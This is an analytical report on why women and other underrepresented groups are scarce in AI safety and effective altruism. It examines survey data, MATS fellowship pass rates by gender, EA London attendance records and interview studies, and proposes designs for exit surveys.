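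Abdulsalam and colleagues collected 796 complete responses from people at universities and companies between November 2023 and March 2024. They recruited heavily through groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Queer in AI, and about 60% of respondents were women, compared with roughly 22% of people in the field. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of AI workers belong to any group, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. It covers AI as a whole and does not separate safety staff from others, including among the 67 respondents from Google DeepMind.

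Just under half of the respondents (384) reported experiencing microaggressions, meaning small slights or everyday acts of bias, because they belonged to an underrepresented group. Respondents with a minority sexual orientation made up 31% of those affected and 21% of the whole sample. The counts imply a rate of about 73% for this group. The rate for people with a disability or chronic condition was about 65%.

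About 46% of the 92 disabled respondents did not feel comfortable discussing physical or cognitive difficulties at work, and 41% were not confident that they could ask for adjustments without harming their careers. Disabled respondents thought about leaving over diversity issues more often than other respondents did. If many disabled people keep quiet about their disabilities at work, employers' records will undercount them.

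Queer in AI's 2021–22 survey had 252 respondents, all reached through the group or its events. About 22% were transgender, 10% were disabled and 30% were neurodivergent (autistic or dyslexic, for example). A lack of community was an obstacle on the way into AI for 77% of respondents, and a lack of role models was one for 74%. People who join a support network are likely to have felt these lacks more than most, so the two percentages are probably too high for LGBTQ researchers in general. Ovalle and colleagues cite a US estimate that LGBTQ people are at least 20% less common in science and engineering than in the population.

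In Queer in AI's survey, 24% of respondents had feared for their physical safety in the previous year, compared with 37% of those in countries that are not safe for queer people. An average for LGBTQ researchers drawn mainly from America and Europe would not show this difference between countries.

### Why overlapping groups disappear

Vargas-Solar (2025), in *Bridging the Divide*, notes that data on the AI workforce are rarely broken down by race, geography, disability or sexual orientation. Data on combinations of these are rarer still, partly because the groups become so small. If the field has about 60 women in technical work, and about 15% of them live outside Europe and North America, as in the EA Survey, that group has about 9 women. AE Studio's sample of 125 would include about 2 of them, who could both be from the same country, such as Australia.

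To protect privacy, Abdulsalam and colleagues reported no group smaller than 30 across employers, so they published no separate results for their 25 transgender respondents. Under the same rule, researchers could not publish separate results for those 9 women even if they surveyed every technical safety researcher in the world.

Researchers usually merge small groups, which can hide the differences a survey was meant to find. In the workplace pilot, white respondents at first seemed about as unhappy as some racial minorities, because white women outnumbered white men by two to one in the sample and women reported worse experiences than men. When the researchers separated the genders, a racial difference appeared, mostly among women and non-binary people. Even for that comparison, they had to combine Black, Latin American and Middle Eastern respondents into a single category to get large enough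 groups.

Application records avoid some of these problems because they accumulate over time. MATS received 989 completed applications from women across the four cohorts for which it has published gender figures. If 15% came from outside Europe and North America, that would be nearly 150 applications, though some women will have applied more than once. A breakdown by gender and country would then easily meet the 30-person rule, which no survey of the field's current staff could do.

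## Who applies to research programmes and who gets in

MATS also recorded what happened to its applicants, so its figures can help show whether women drop out before applying, during selection or afterwards. Each stage would need a different response. If a fellowship rejects women too often, it should look at its reviewers and tests. If few women apply, it should look at how it advertises and where its applicants come from.

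### Finding the stage where a group drops out

The usual method compares a group's share at four points: among people qualified to apply, among applicants, among those who pass selection, and among those still in the field some years later. The share falls wherever the group gets through at a lower rate than everyone else. For women and men, each step changes the ratio between them by a simple rule:

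$$\frac{\text{women after}}{\text{men after}} = \frac{\text{women before}}{\text{men before}} \times \frac{p_W}{p_M}$$

$p_W$ and $p_M$ are the proportions of women and men who get through that step. Suppose 400 women and 600 men are qualified for a fellowship, and 10% of the women and 20% of the men apply. That gives 40 women and 120 men, so women fall from 40% of the pool to 25% of applicants. If the fellowship accepts a quarter of the applicants from each group, it takes 10 women and 30 men, and women's share stays at 25%. Five years later, 5 of the women and 24 of the men still work in the field, so women's share is down to 17%. Both drops happen outside the selection step, so changing the selection process would not prevent them.

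Programmes usually know only how many people apply and how many get in. Nobody keeps a list of everyone who is qualified, and finding out who stays in the field means tracking people for years.

A fair comparison between groups must also account for other differences between them, such as seniority. The Bennett School (2026), at the University of Cambridge, examined who applied for research grants, how much they asked for and who received an award. Senior academics were more likely to apply, asked for more and were more likely to receive an award, and all three measures varied by discipline. Women are underrepresented among the university's senior academics, so a gap between men's and women's grants could appear even if funders treated equally senior men and women alike.

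### Four cohorts of MATS applicants

A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, the programme's tenth cohort. MATS used a language model to screen out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. It then used language models to score the rest against written criteria, and 804 reached the last stage, where mentors reviewed the applicants who wanted to work with them. Mentors ranked 189 applicants they would take, and MATS made 126 offers.

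Those counts aren't broken down by gender. MATS gives a gender breakdown for only one outcome, whether an applicant "passed the mentors' bar", across four cohorts. It doesn't define the phrase, which presumably means that at least one mentor thought the applicant was good enough to accept.

| Cohort | Women among applicants who gave a gender | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
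| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 126 of 517 (24%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 31 of 377 (8.2%) |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 228 of 845 (27%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 42 of 597 (7.0%) |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 205 of 700 (29%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 45 of 484 (9.3%) |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 430 of 1,373 (31%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) |
| All four | 989 of 3,435 (29%) | 77 of 989 (7.8%) | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) |

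Women passed more often than men in two cohorts and less often in the other two. Adding the cohorts together gives a more stable estimate. The men's rate is 194 / 2,376 = 8.17% and the women's is 77 / 989 = 7.79%, so the gap is about 0.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for a gap between two rates is

$$(p_M - p_W) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_M(1-p_M)}{n_M} + \frac{p_W(1-p_W)}{n_W}}$$

where $n_M$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of men and women. The square root comes to 0.0102, and 1.96 times that is 0.020, or 2 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from about −1.6 points, with women ahead, to +2.4 points, with men ahead.

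If women had passed at the men's rate, about 81 would have passed over the two years instead of 77. If as many women as men had applied, and women had passed at their actual rate, about 185 women would have passed. So most of this programme's gender imbalance, relative to a population that is half women, arises before people apply.

Because only about 8% of applicants pass, an interval of −1.6 to +2.4 percentage points is wide in relative terms. The women's pass rate could be anywhere from about 26% below the men's to 23% above it. A 26% shortfall would be a serious problem for the women concerned, but it would still be smaller than the one before application, where the ratio of women to men drops from about 1 to 0.42.

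Women were 29% of these MATS applicants, which is close to their share of AI jobs and well above the 16% reported for AI research roles. But neither figure is a good benchmark for applicants for governance work, and nobody has estimated how many people of each gender are qualified for a programme that covers both technical and governance research.

Equal pass rates also don't prove that reviewers are fair. If women tend to apply only when they are very well qualified, female applicants will be stronger on average than male applicants, and a fair process would pass them at a higher rate. MATS could test this by comparing men and women with similar scores on the work they submitted, but its analysis of gender doesn't include this comparison.

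### Missing answers, repeat applicants and research tracks

The gender table covers only 3,435 (59%) of the 5,838 completed applications that MATS reports for the four cohorts. By comparison, the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, reports that only 4.1% of applicants for barristers' training posts in the 2023–24 round did not state their sex, even though the question was optional. MATS could probably get far more applicants to answer.

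The 2,403 missing applicants could change the result. If 700 of them were women, of whom 5% passed, and 1,700 were men, of whom 10% passed, the overall rates would be 6.6% for women and 8.9% for men, a gap six times as large as the one in the table. There is no particular reason to think this happened. However, people who decline to state their gender may do so because they expect it to count against them, and the recorded data don't show how they fared.

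The table also leaves out people who started an application but did not finish it. MATS accepted 4.3% of those who began the first stage in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, so roughly four in ten dropped out. If women dropped out more often than men, neither the applicants' column nor the pass rates would show it.

MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants in summer 2026 but only 6.2% of first-time applicants, mostly because returning applicants were more likely to clear the early stages. Because the share of women has been rising, women may be more likely than men to be first-time applicants. If 20% of women and 30% of men were returning, and MATS treated both sexes identically, mentors would be expected to rank 8.0% of women and 8.9% of men. That 0.9-point gap would account for much of the 1.3 points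 by which women trailed men in that cohort. People who reapply also appear more than once in the pooled figures, so the true interval is a little wider than the formula gives.

The choice of research area could have a similar effect. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 8.7% of applicants who chose the empirical track, which involves experiments on AI models, and 6.7% of those who chose policy and strategy. If 80% of men and 50% of women chose the empirical track and the rest chose policy, ranking both sexes at the same rate within each track would still produce overall rates of 8.3% for men and 7.7% for women. Many applicants chose several tracks, so this arithmetic shows only the likely size of the effect. A table of results by gender and track would show the actual effect.

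### Who published the figures

These figures come from a set of 31 unsigned analyses published on a general web-hosting service, not on the programme's own site. The overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and draws on application data, mentors' ratings, alumni publications and a survey of former fellows.

MATS staff, or someone working for them, almost certainly produced the analyses, which use records only the programme would hold and make recommendations for its next selection round. The analyses also mention a colleague called Sanyu, who noticed a fault in the application form and, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, re-scored older applications by the new method. MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes a programme manager who runs the application process.

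An AI system probably wrote much of the text. The notes mention a bug "saved to project memory" and a set of automated software tests, which are typical of work by a coding assistant. This is only an inference, but it would help explain why several written conclusions disagree with the tables beside them:

- One page claims that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification has grown, while its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%.
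- Another claims that applicants to the compute infrastructure track cleared most stages more often than empirical applicants. In the table they did worse at every stage.
- The same page puts the proportion of final-stage applicants whom mentors ranked at about 30%, although 189 out of 804 is 24%.
- The number of people who reached the final stage is 804 on one page and 1,064 on another.

The gender table is more consistent. Its percentages match its counts, and each cohort has at least as many applicants in total as applicants with a recorded gender. The outcome is less certain because, according to the notes, it is a proxy for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 and the actual outcome only for 9.0 and 10.0. In the later two cohorts alone, 51 of 635 women (8.0%) and 121 of 1,402 men (8.6%) passed, a gap of 0.6 points (interval −2.0 to +3.2), so the conclusion is much the same but less precise.

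Another discrepancy concerns the sixth cohort, in summer 2024, which the analysis leaves out on the grounds that MATS collected no demographic data that year. But MATS had earlier described the research interests of 719 people who applied for summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 and shared their gender. Only 517 winter applicants have a recorded gender, so about 200 of the 719 must have applied for summer, unless the earlier count included unfinished applications.

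### Research interests of men and women

Among those 719 applicants, MATS compared the percentages of men and women interested in each research area. Men were more often interested in mechanistic interpretability, and women in AI governance and cooperative AI. MATS connected the cooperative AI result with AE Studio's survey, in which women were less in favour than men of "controlling" AI systems and more in favour of "coexistence" with them.

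The figures compare stated interests, and applicants could choose several, so the figures don't show that men and women would refuse to work on other topics. They also cover only people who applied to a programme that was then mostly technical. A woman interested only in governance had little reason to apply, so the difference in interests among possible recruits may be larger than the figures suggest.

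Because of these preferences, MATS can influence who applies without any rule about gender. It chooses its mentors first and then picks fellows to suit them, so a cohort with many interpretability mentors will appeal more to men. In winter 2023–24, about half of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability. MATS then decided to reduce interpretability's share and support more governance mentors. By summer 2026, 20% of applicants chose the policy and strategy track and 17% chose technical governance, though some chose both.

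The share of women among applicants rose by seven percentage points between MATS cohorts 7.0 and 10.0 (interval about 2.5 to 11.4), so chance is an unlikely explanation. More governance places could be one reason, but MATS says its data can't separate the effect of changes to the programme from changes in who wants to enter the field. MATS already has the records to count female applicants by track, which would show whether the rise came mainly from governance or also from technical research.

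Choosing research topics mainly by which sex prefers them would be a mistake. The case for more governance mentors depends on whether the field needs more governance research. If it does, a higher share of women among applicants is a welcome side effect, but the share of women on technical teams may not change.

### Outreach and the wording of calls

Most of the gender imbalance at MATS arises before application, so outreach could change more than a better selection process could. In summer 2026, women would have made up 40% of applicants with a recorded gender if 629 had applied instead of 430. If the extra 199 had passed at the same rate as the other women, about 14 more women would have passed. Raising the pass rate of the 430 who applied to match the men's would have added about six. Places are limited, so in either case some of these women would have taken places that would otherwise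 have gone to other people.

Outreach can lower women's pass rate while increasing the number of women who pass. Suppose the extra 199 women were somewhat less prepared and only 4% of them passed. The number of women passing would rise from 30 to 38, but their pass rate would fall from 7.0% to 6.0%. Anyone who looked only at pass rates might conclude that the reviewers had become more biased. A programme that tries outreach should therefore report how many women apply and how many pass, as well as the rate.

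The wording of a call for applications matters when qualified people rule themselves out. MATS tells applicants that it looks for talent that traditional pipelines overlook, and that technical researchers can apply without machine learning experience. In winter 2023–24 it described an ideal candidate with postgraduate-level research experience, then encouraged people who fell short of this to apply anyway, saying it had accepted many applicants who had not expected to get in. This seems sensible, since readers can easily mistake ideal qualities for requirements. Whether the encouragement brought in more women is unknown, because every applicant saw the same message.

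The time an application takes may matter more than its wording. One mentor that winter asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and no more than 16, on a small research problem. MATS defended demanding applications as a more reliable measure of ability, and accepted that they would put off some promising people. Applicants with young children or a second job have much more trouble finding ten hours. If more women than men are in that position, a task like this will reduce the share of women even when the mentor marks fairly. Giving long tasks only to a few finalists after a short first stage, or paying applicants for them, would reduce the burden.

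A programme could test outreach and wording cheaply by sending one version of a call for applications to a randomly chosen half of its university contacts and another version to the rest. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of women from 29% to 34% only if each version attracted about 1,350 applicants who stated their gender, or 2,700 in all. That is twice as many as the largest MATS cohort attracted. Several fellowships could pool their results, or MATS could repeat the test over two or three rounds. No AI safety programme seems to have published such a trial.

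### Anonymised review

MATS first used what it calls "partially-blinded" review for its summer 2026 cohort. It doesn't say which details it hid, or from whom. It also moved more of the reviewing from individual mentors to a central process at the same time, so either change could explain any difference in results.

Women's pass rate relative to men's did not clearly change under partial blinding in summer 2026. In the three earlier cohorts combined, 8.4% of women and 8.1% of men passed. In summer 2026, the rates were 7.0% and 8.3%. Relative to men, women did about 1.6 points worse than before, but the interval runs from 5.6 points worse to 2.4 points better. One cohort is too small to show whether partial blinding helped, harmed or had no effect. MATS plans to keep tracking the figures.

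The best-known trial of anonymous review comes from astronomy. In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope, began requiring astronomers to write proposals without revealing who they were. Reviewers judged the science before they saw the team's names. In the first round, 8.7% of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0% of those led by men, after many rounds in which men had done better. Only about 40 proposals succeeded, so one or two different decisions would have put men ahead again. There was also no comparison group of proposals reviewed under the old system at the same time.

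Anonymous review is harder for fellowships than for telescope proposals, because fellowships select people and much of the evidence identifies them. At MATS, applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation were 12.4 percentage points more likely to be ranked by a mentor than those without one. Part of that advantage probably reflects experience, since people with such references have usually done relevant work. But a reviewer who sees the reference knows which organisation the applicant comes from and may know the applicant too. Many people in the field have met, so removing names from a CV that lists papers and former supervisors will often hide very little.

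Language models that score applications can also infer gender from the hobbies and activities on a CV, even when the name has been removed. MATS used models for its first two stages, which removed almost two-thirds of applicants in summer 2026. A simple check would be to score the same applications twice, changing only the gendered details. If the scores differ, the programme can correct the process before anyone loses a place.

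Anonymous review also can't correct criteria that favour one group. For empirical applicants, MATS gave research skills half of the total score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. It then multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the experience came from a distant field. An applicant who scored 8 out of 10 on everything would total 8 with directly relevant research experience, but 6.4 with experience from a distant field. This will disadvantage women if they come from distant fields more often than men do, whether or not the scorer knows their gender, though it may well be the right way to find people who can start work quickly.

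One criterion that looks easier to give up is the general programming test from CodeSignal that MATS has used. In three cohorts, scores on the test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated their work, and MATS recommends using it less. This evidence is limited because mentors rated only the fellows who got in, and those with poor scores probably had other strengths. Still, if the test adds little information and more men than women have practised that sort of programming, dropping it would help women with little effect on the quality of the cohort. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found a small sign that dropping the test would also lose a few good people. MATS had advanced 14 applicants because of high CodeSignal scores, although their other scores fell short. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal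 way.

Hiding applicants' gender can reduce the number of women admitted if some reviewers currently favour women in close cases, because anonymous review removes that help along with any bias against them. A programme should decide before introducing anonymous review whether it wants equal treatment or a higher share of women, because it may judge the same result differently depending on the aim.

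### Who stays afterwards

After the main programme, MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS says it accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts, but gives no figures by gender. Even with those figures, a single cohort would be too small to estimate women's success rate precisely. If 24 of 30 women got an extension, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 63% to 91%.

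Women made up 28% of the people who met the mentors' standard over the four cohorts, but only about 10% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey. Several things could explain the difference. Many of the women at MATS may work on governance, which the survey didn't cover, and most alignment researchers entered the field before these cohorts. The survey may also have missed women, and women may find jobs less often than men after a fellowship or leave sooner. To show which explanations are right, MATS would need to publish where its fellows were working two or three years later, by gender and research area.

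Other AI safety fellowships don't appear to publish pass rates by gender, so it is unclear whether MATS is typical. The National School of Healthcare Science's *Gender of direct entry applicants at each stage of STP recruitment* shows that publishing such data is practical. It charts applicants' gender through four stages of selection for a British scientific training programme. If several AI safety fellowships published the same kind of data, along with the number of missing answers and the research area, researchers could combine it to detect gaps that they couldn't detect from a single programme's data.

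## What people say when asked why they stay away or leave

Application records can show where women drop out, but not why, and very few people in AI safety have asked them and published the answers. Most of the published interviews and surveys come from effective altruism (EA). The two communities overlap, but women are about a quarter of EA's survey respondents, compared with a tenth in AI safety, and many EA members care most about poverty or animals. People also attend EA events in their spare time, so deciding to stop going to a monthly social is a much smaller decision than giving up a research career.

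### Regulars at EA London

EA London, the movement's local group, has attendance records for 2016 to 2018. They appear in *Why do EA events attract more men than women?*, by a woman who was a regular herself. Nearly as many women as men tried the group, but far fewer became regulars:

| Events attended | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 681 | 601 | 47% |
| At least 2 | 208 | 120 | 37% |
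| At least 4 | 94 | 37 | 28% |
| At least 7 | 44 | 12 | 21% |

About 31% of the men came back after their first event, compared with 20% of the women (the interval for the gap is 6 to 15 percentage points). Women were about two-thirds as likely as men to continue at each step in the table, so an off-putting first event can't fully explain the gap. People who first came late in the period had less time to return, which would exaggerate the gap if women were overrepresented among them.

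In summer 2018 the author ran two focus groups, one with four men and one with three women, including herself. She chose the most frequent attendees of each sex, excluding paid staff, and asked both groups the same questions. She then marked every drawback and benefit mentioned in the transcripts.

The men and women gave similar answers. They had come for the ideas, and they valued the learning, career contacts, companionship and shared values. The drawback they mentioned most was the time it took. Both groups often felt ill-informed, and one participant thought most people in EA had PhDs. Some had tired of the socials, where talking to newcomers meant repeating the same conversations.

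The women put more weight on time, especially the other events they would miss by coming. They also said they had to defend feminist views they could take for granted elsewhere, and they recalled some clumsy advances. One disliked having to challenge people about their beliefs. But they stressed that drawbacks specific to women were not a major factor in whether they came.

That last finding is weak evidence about the women who stopped coming, because the focus group drew on the most frequent attenders, and only 12 of the 601 women attended seven or more events. Women who strongly minded the anti-feminist remarks would probably have left much earlier. The author makes this point herself and asks for interviews with women who came to three or more events and then stopped.

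The attendance records by type of event may matter more for AI safety. Men made up 60% to 70% of attendees at socials, while lectures, projects and career coaching were closer to balanced. If AI safety follows the same pattern, women will learn the material as well as men do but meet fewer of the people who hire. They could then miss out on jobs, because employers in the field find it easier to hire someone they already know.

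### A workshop in Rotterdam

About 60 people, roughly 40 of them women, attended a session on the gender gap at EAGxRotterdam, an EA conference, in November 2022. In groups of five, they spent 15 minutes discussing why EA has relatively few women and another 15 discussing what to do about it. *Bridging EA's Gender Gap* (Bakker and Bos, 2023) sorts the groups' handwritten notes into themes.

Participants suspected that groups with many men tend to bring in more men, particularly when they recruit from science and engineering courses. They noticed few women among the keynote speakers. Some felt that men dominated discussions and took women less seriously, or that joining a group of men was intimidating. One person described people competing over who had the best "epistemics", or habits of reasoning. Other groups thought that the high stakes of effective altruism work might cause more self-doubt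 in women, or that people from mostly female fields such as social science couldn't see how they would be useful.

Bakker and Bos present these causes as guesses. Their summary doesn't show how many groups named each one, and the organisers' prompts probably influenced the answers. All the participants had chosen to attend an EA conference, though some had known about EA for only a few weeks. The workshop is a good source of hypotheses from people who know the community, most of them women, but it can't show which causes matter most.

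In the comments, one reader argued that the gender ratio could hardly change while EA recruited from a few male-dominated subjects. Another replied that recruitment had not been the problem in London, where about as many women as men came once but fewer of the women returned. A third suggested that both could be right, because the women who tried the group may have studied different subjects from the men, and people from some subjects may be less likely to return.

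The third reader's idea could explain the whole London gap only if the differences were large. Suppose 40% of people from technical subjects came back for a second event, but only 10% of everyone else did. To produce the observed return rates of 31% for men and 20% for women, about 68% of the men and 33% of the women would have to come from technical subjects. That could be true of a group like this one, but the published figures don't include attendees' subjects.

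### Interviews that stayed private

The inquiry closest to AI safety is one Claire Short made before she founded Athena, a mentoring programme for women in alignment research. She wrote on the EA Forum that she based the programme mainly on recent interviews with women in alignment and in EA, which had revealed "specific patterns and issues". She doesn't appear to have published how many women she interviewed, what she asked or what they answered.

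*Announcing Athena* (2023) lists hurdles that women may face, including bias, family duties, unwanted romantic approaches, isolation and a lack of other women, but doesn't specify which came up in the interviews. The programme's funding application on Manifund calls the field's culture potentially "very unwelcoming" and doesn't mention the interviews.

A woman who had worked full-time in AI safety for five years gave a fuller account in the comments on the announcement. She was often the only woman at lab meetings and workshops, and very often the only one who wasn't married to a man who was also there. This didn't bother her, which she attributed to a quirk of her personality, but she thought other women could reasonably be reluctant to join. She found the field less openly hostile to women than neighbouring communities, but said that unintentional but systematic behaviour made it harder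 for women to stay and advance. She also saw many more women among researchers who had joined in the previous two years than among those who had joined at least five years earlier. She said she would have preferred better data to her own experience.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, has the largest set of interviews. Its community health team began a project on the experiences of women and gender minorities in December 2022. The team planned to start by gathering existing data from the EA Survey, conference feedback forms and reports people had made to it (*Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women...*, 2023). It later interviewed about 40 women and non-binary people, wrote a long internal document and shared recommendations with EA organisations and local groups. It has not published the results, for what a staff member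 called bureaucratic reasons. *EA sexual harassment* (2026) still found no published output in May 2026.

*Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) introduced a separate survey for the same team, mainly on harassment and other gender-related experiences. Its results don't appear to be public either. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold stories from a small community where readers could identify the people involved, but a weaker reason to withhold a count of how many of the 40 had thought about leaving, and why.

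Between 2017 and 2022, a CEA staff member also interviewed women on behalf of four EA organisations with especially homogeneous staff. Some of the women had worked or interned at these organisations, and others had turned down jobs there.

Several women found it discouraging when colleagues mistook them for visitors or for operations staff, who handle administration and events. With few other women around, they felt that speaking up was riskier and that their mistakes would reflect on women in general. They found it insulting to be told they had been invited because of their demographics. The interviewer reported these as themes, without numbers, and in most cases wasn't sure that the interviews had led to useful changes.

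Nobody appears to have published an interview study or survey of women in AI safety in 2025 or 2026.

### How men and women arrive, and how satisfied they are

The EA Survey has much larger samples, though it reaches mainly people who are still involved. In 2024 it asked respondents where they had first heard of effective altruism:

| First heard of EA through | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A personal contact | 25.5% | 15.2% |
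| 80,000 Hours (a careers advice organisation) | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| A local or university group | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten (a blog popular with rationalists) | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| A podcast | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| LessWrong | 3.6% | 7.7% |

Women made up about 39% of the men and women who came through a personal contact and 15% of those who came through LessWrong, assuming the people who answered this question had the same gender mix as the whole sample. The 15% is close to the share of women in LessWrong's own census. Women were also less likely than men to call LessWrong important for getting involved (11% against 24%) and more likely to credit personal contacts (52% against 43%). AI safety relies more on LessWrong than the rest of EA does, so a larger share of its newcomers are probably men.

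Women who stay are slightly less satisfied than men. In the *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, men rated their satisfaction with the community 7.31 out of 10 on average, and everyone else rated theirs 6.93. In 2024, the averages were 7.24 and 6.88. Women made up about 84% of "everyone else" in 2024, and the rest were non-binary or described their gender in their own words. Men also rated themselves slightly more likely to still be involved in three years, by 0.22 points on a 7-point scale in 2022 and 0.17 points in 2024. The gaps remained after the survey team adjusted for engagement, age, race and other differences.

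These differences are small. In 2022, a randomly chosen man would be more satisfied than another randomly chosen respondent about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The team found no significant difference in satisfaction between white and non-white respondents in either year. Women and non-binary attendees at EA Global, CEA's main conference series, rated how welcome they felt at 4.46 out of 5, and men at 4.56.

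### The people nobody asks

A small gap in satisfaction among current members can greatly understate the problem, because the least satisfied people are the most likely to have left. Suppose 100 men and 100 women join a group, and 20 of the men and 40 of the women have a bad time. If the unhappy people would rate the group 4 out of 10 and everyone else would rate it 8, the average is 7.2 for men and 6.4 for women, a gap of 0.8. If three-quarters of the unhappy people then leave, the averages among those who remain are about 7.8 for men and 7.4 for women. The gap has more than halved, although nobody's experience has improved and the group has lost 30 women and 15 men.

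Interviewing only the people who left can't show whether the reasons they give set them apart from those who stayed. If 60% of women who left say they were short of time, but 60% of the women who stayed are also short of time, that shortage doesn't by itself explain why some left. In London, the regulars complained about lack of time too, but they kept coming.

People who never joined the field are the hardest to find. One approach is to interview people in a neighbouring field, whether or not they care about safety. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes how Vael Gates did this in February and March 2022, speaking to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the risks of advanced AI. Only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to the summary in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Some were willing to work on it, while others felt unqualified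 or wanted to see more literature first. Many more AI researchers will have heard of alignment by now, but people can still be missing from a field without having rejected it.

The 2021 AI Safety Support survey asked respondents why they did not work on AI safety. The analysis of their answers compares people in industry with people in universities, but not men with women. If the survey recorded gender, someone could make that comparison from the existing answers.

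### Testing the explanations

If fewer women work in AI safety because they are less interested in it, women should be less likely than men to choose the work even when they know what it involves and have no experience of the community. Differences in research interests among MATS applicants support this explanation for the choice between interpretability and governance, but they are weaker evidence about AI safety as a whole.

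The London write-up questioned whether EA's ideas kept women away, because women were as likely as men to attend lectures on EA topics but less likely to come to a Disney princess film marathon. It also cited a survey that found women more open to EA's ideas. A critic replied that the survey measured goodwill towards charity rather than interest in what is distinctive about EA. The critic also pointed out, rightly, that focus groups of the keenest attenders couldn't settle the matter.

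In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment survey of Californians, 41% of men and 25% of women thought AI would support them as informed voters and citizens. This difference doesn't explain why women stay away from AI safety, because distrust of AI might make a woman keener to work on its safety or put her off the subject. A better test would show students plain descriptions of several safety jobs, without naming any organisation, and ask which they would consider.

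If the small technical pool is the explanation, women's share of alignment research should match their share of people with the right training, and women with that training should join and stay as often as men. AE Studio's figures are compatible with the first prediction. This explanation has the best numerical evidence, but it can't account for governance, and the London records suggest that women may also leave sooner. Nobody has compared how long men and women with similar degrees stay in AI safety.

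**Recruitment through male networks.** The evidence for this explanation is better for websites than for personal contacts. LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten bring in far more men than women. If men mostly told their male friends, the people who arrive through a personal contact should also be mostly men, but in the EA Survey that group has an unusually high share of women. The survey's published results don't give the contact's gender, however, and some of these women may have come through a partner (family members, including partners, made up 17% of the contacts that respondents described). Programmes could test the explanation for personal contacts by asking each applicant who told them about the programme, and whether that person was a man or a woman.

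**Low confidence.** Both men and women in the London focus groups described feelings of inadequacy, and the Rotterdam idea about high stakes was speculation. If qualified women often ruled themselves out, the women who applied to MATS should have passed more often than the men. They passed at about the same rate, which is mild evidence against a large effect, unless reviewers marked women down by a similar amount. Programmes could measure confidence by asking applicants to estimate their chance of getting in and comparing the estimates with the scores on their work.

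**A lack of role models.** Few MATS mentors are women, but it is unclear whether this drives junior women away. The five-year researcher believed that more accessible senior women would help, and the Rotterdam groups asked for more female speakers. A proper test would compare how many women stay after working with a female mentor versus a male one, ideally with partly random matching. With so few female mentors, that would take several cohorts.

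**Care duties and money.** *Announcing Athena* mentions family obligations but gives no data. When the London women mentioned time, the author thought they mainly meant other events they could have gone to, and only one student in the two groups brought up money. Neither finding rules these causes out, because parents of small children and people with second jobs are unlikely to be near the top of an attendance list. If care duties matter, the gap in participation between men and women should widen in their thirties, and part-time or remote places should narrow it. The EA Survey collects age and gender, so its team could already check whether women in their thirties stop responding sooner than men of the same age.

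Some women say an unwelcoming culture drives women away, but the evidence so far is testimony. In the discussion of *EA sexual harassment*, one commenter said she knew women who had left because they were tired of the sexism, and that she was much happier since pulling back from EA meetups. Under Athena's announcement, an anonymous woman wrote that the critical replies would put her off starting a project in AI safety or EA. The case would be stronger if women who left named the culture more often than men who left, or if groups kept more women after changing how they behave.

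Such accounts show that culture deters some women, and the gap in satisfaction suggests the same. They don't show how many women it deters or whether that number is high compared with other technical fields, and the London regulars, who thought the problem minor, can't answer either question.

### What an exit survey would need

A useful exit survey would start from a complete list of people who reached a given point, such as finishing an introductory course or beginning an application to MATS. It would contact all of them a year or two later, including the men and the people who stayed. An open question about the main reason for leaving should come before any list of possible reasons, because a list suggests answers, as the prompts in Rotterdam may have done. The survey report should give separate response rates for men and women.

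"I was too busy" is a polite answer and often a true one, but asking what people did with the time instead would tell us more. A woman who left an AI safety reading group because she had a new baby and a woman who left it for another evening reading group both lacked time, but only the second woman's choice shows that the original group could have been better.

It would help even more if programmes asked newcomers at the start about their confidence, caring duties, subject and reasons for joining. They could then compare those who left with those who stayed, without relying on anyone's memory of why they left.

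Somebody outside the programme should run the survey. People who leave one AI safety organisation often want a job or a reference from another, and they may not give frank answers to a former mentor's colleagues.

A survey could get enough replies at the early stages to compare women's and men's reasons for leaving. If 35% of the women who left and 20% of the men would name the culture as a reason, the survey would need about 138 replies from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If four in ten women who began a MATS application gave up, as applicants in general did in summer 2025, about 660 women did not finish across the four cohorts with gender data. Replies from a quarter of them would be enough.

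Later stages have too few people for statistical analysis. A MATS cohort has perhaps 35 women, and if a third of them leave the field within three years, that is about a dozen people. One interviewer could speak to all of them and to a similar number of the men who left, then repeat the interviews with each cohort until a pattern began to appear.

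## Critical comments and reviews as a deterrent

People who call the culture unwelcoming often mean the way its members criticise each other's writing. Some argue that this keeps women out. In their account, forums reward people who find errors, so newcomers' first posts attract criticism. Some newcomers then stop posting, and women either stop more often than men or never post because they see how others are treated. Each step could be true without the next, and the claim about women has the least evidence.

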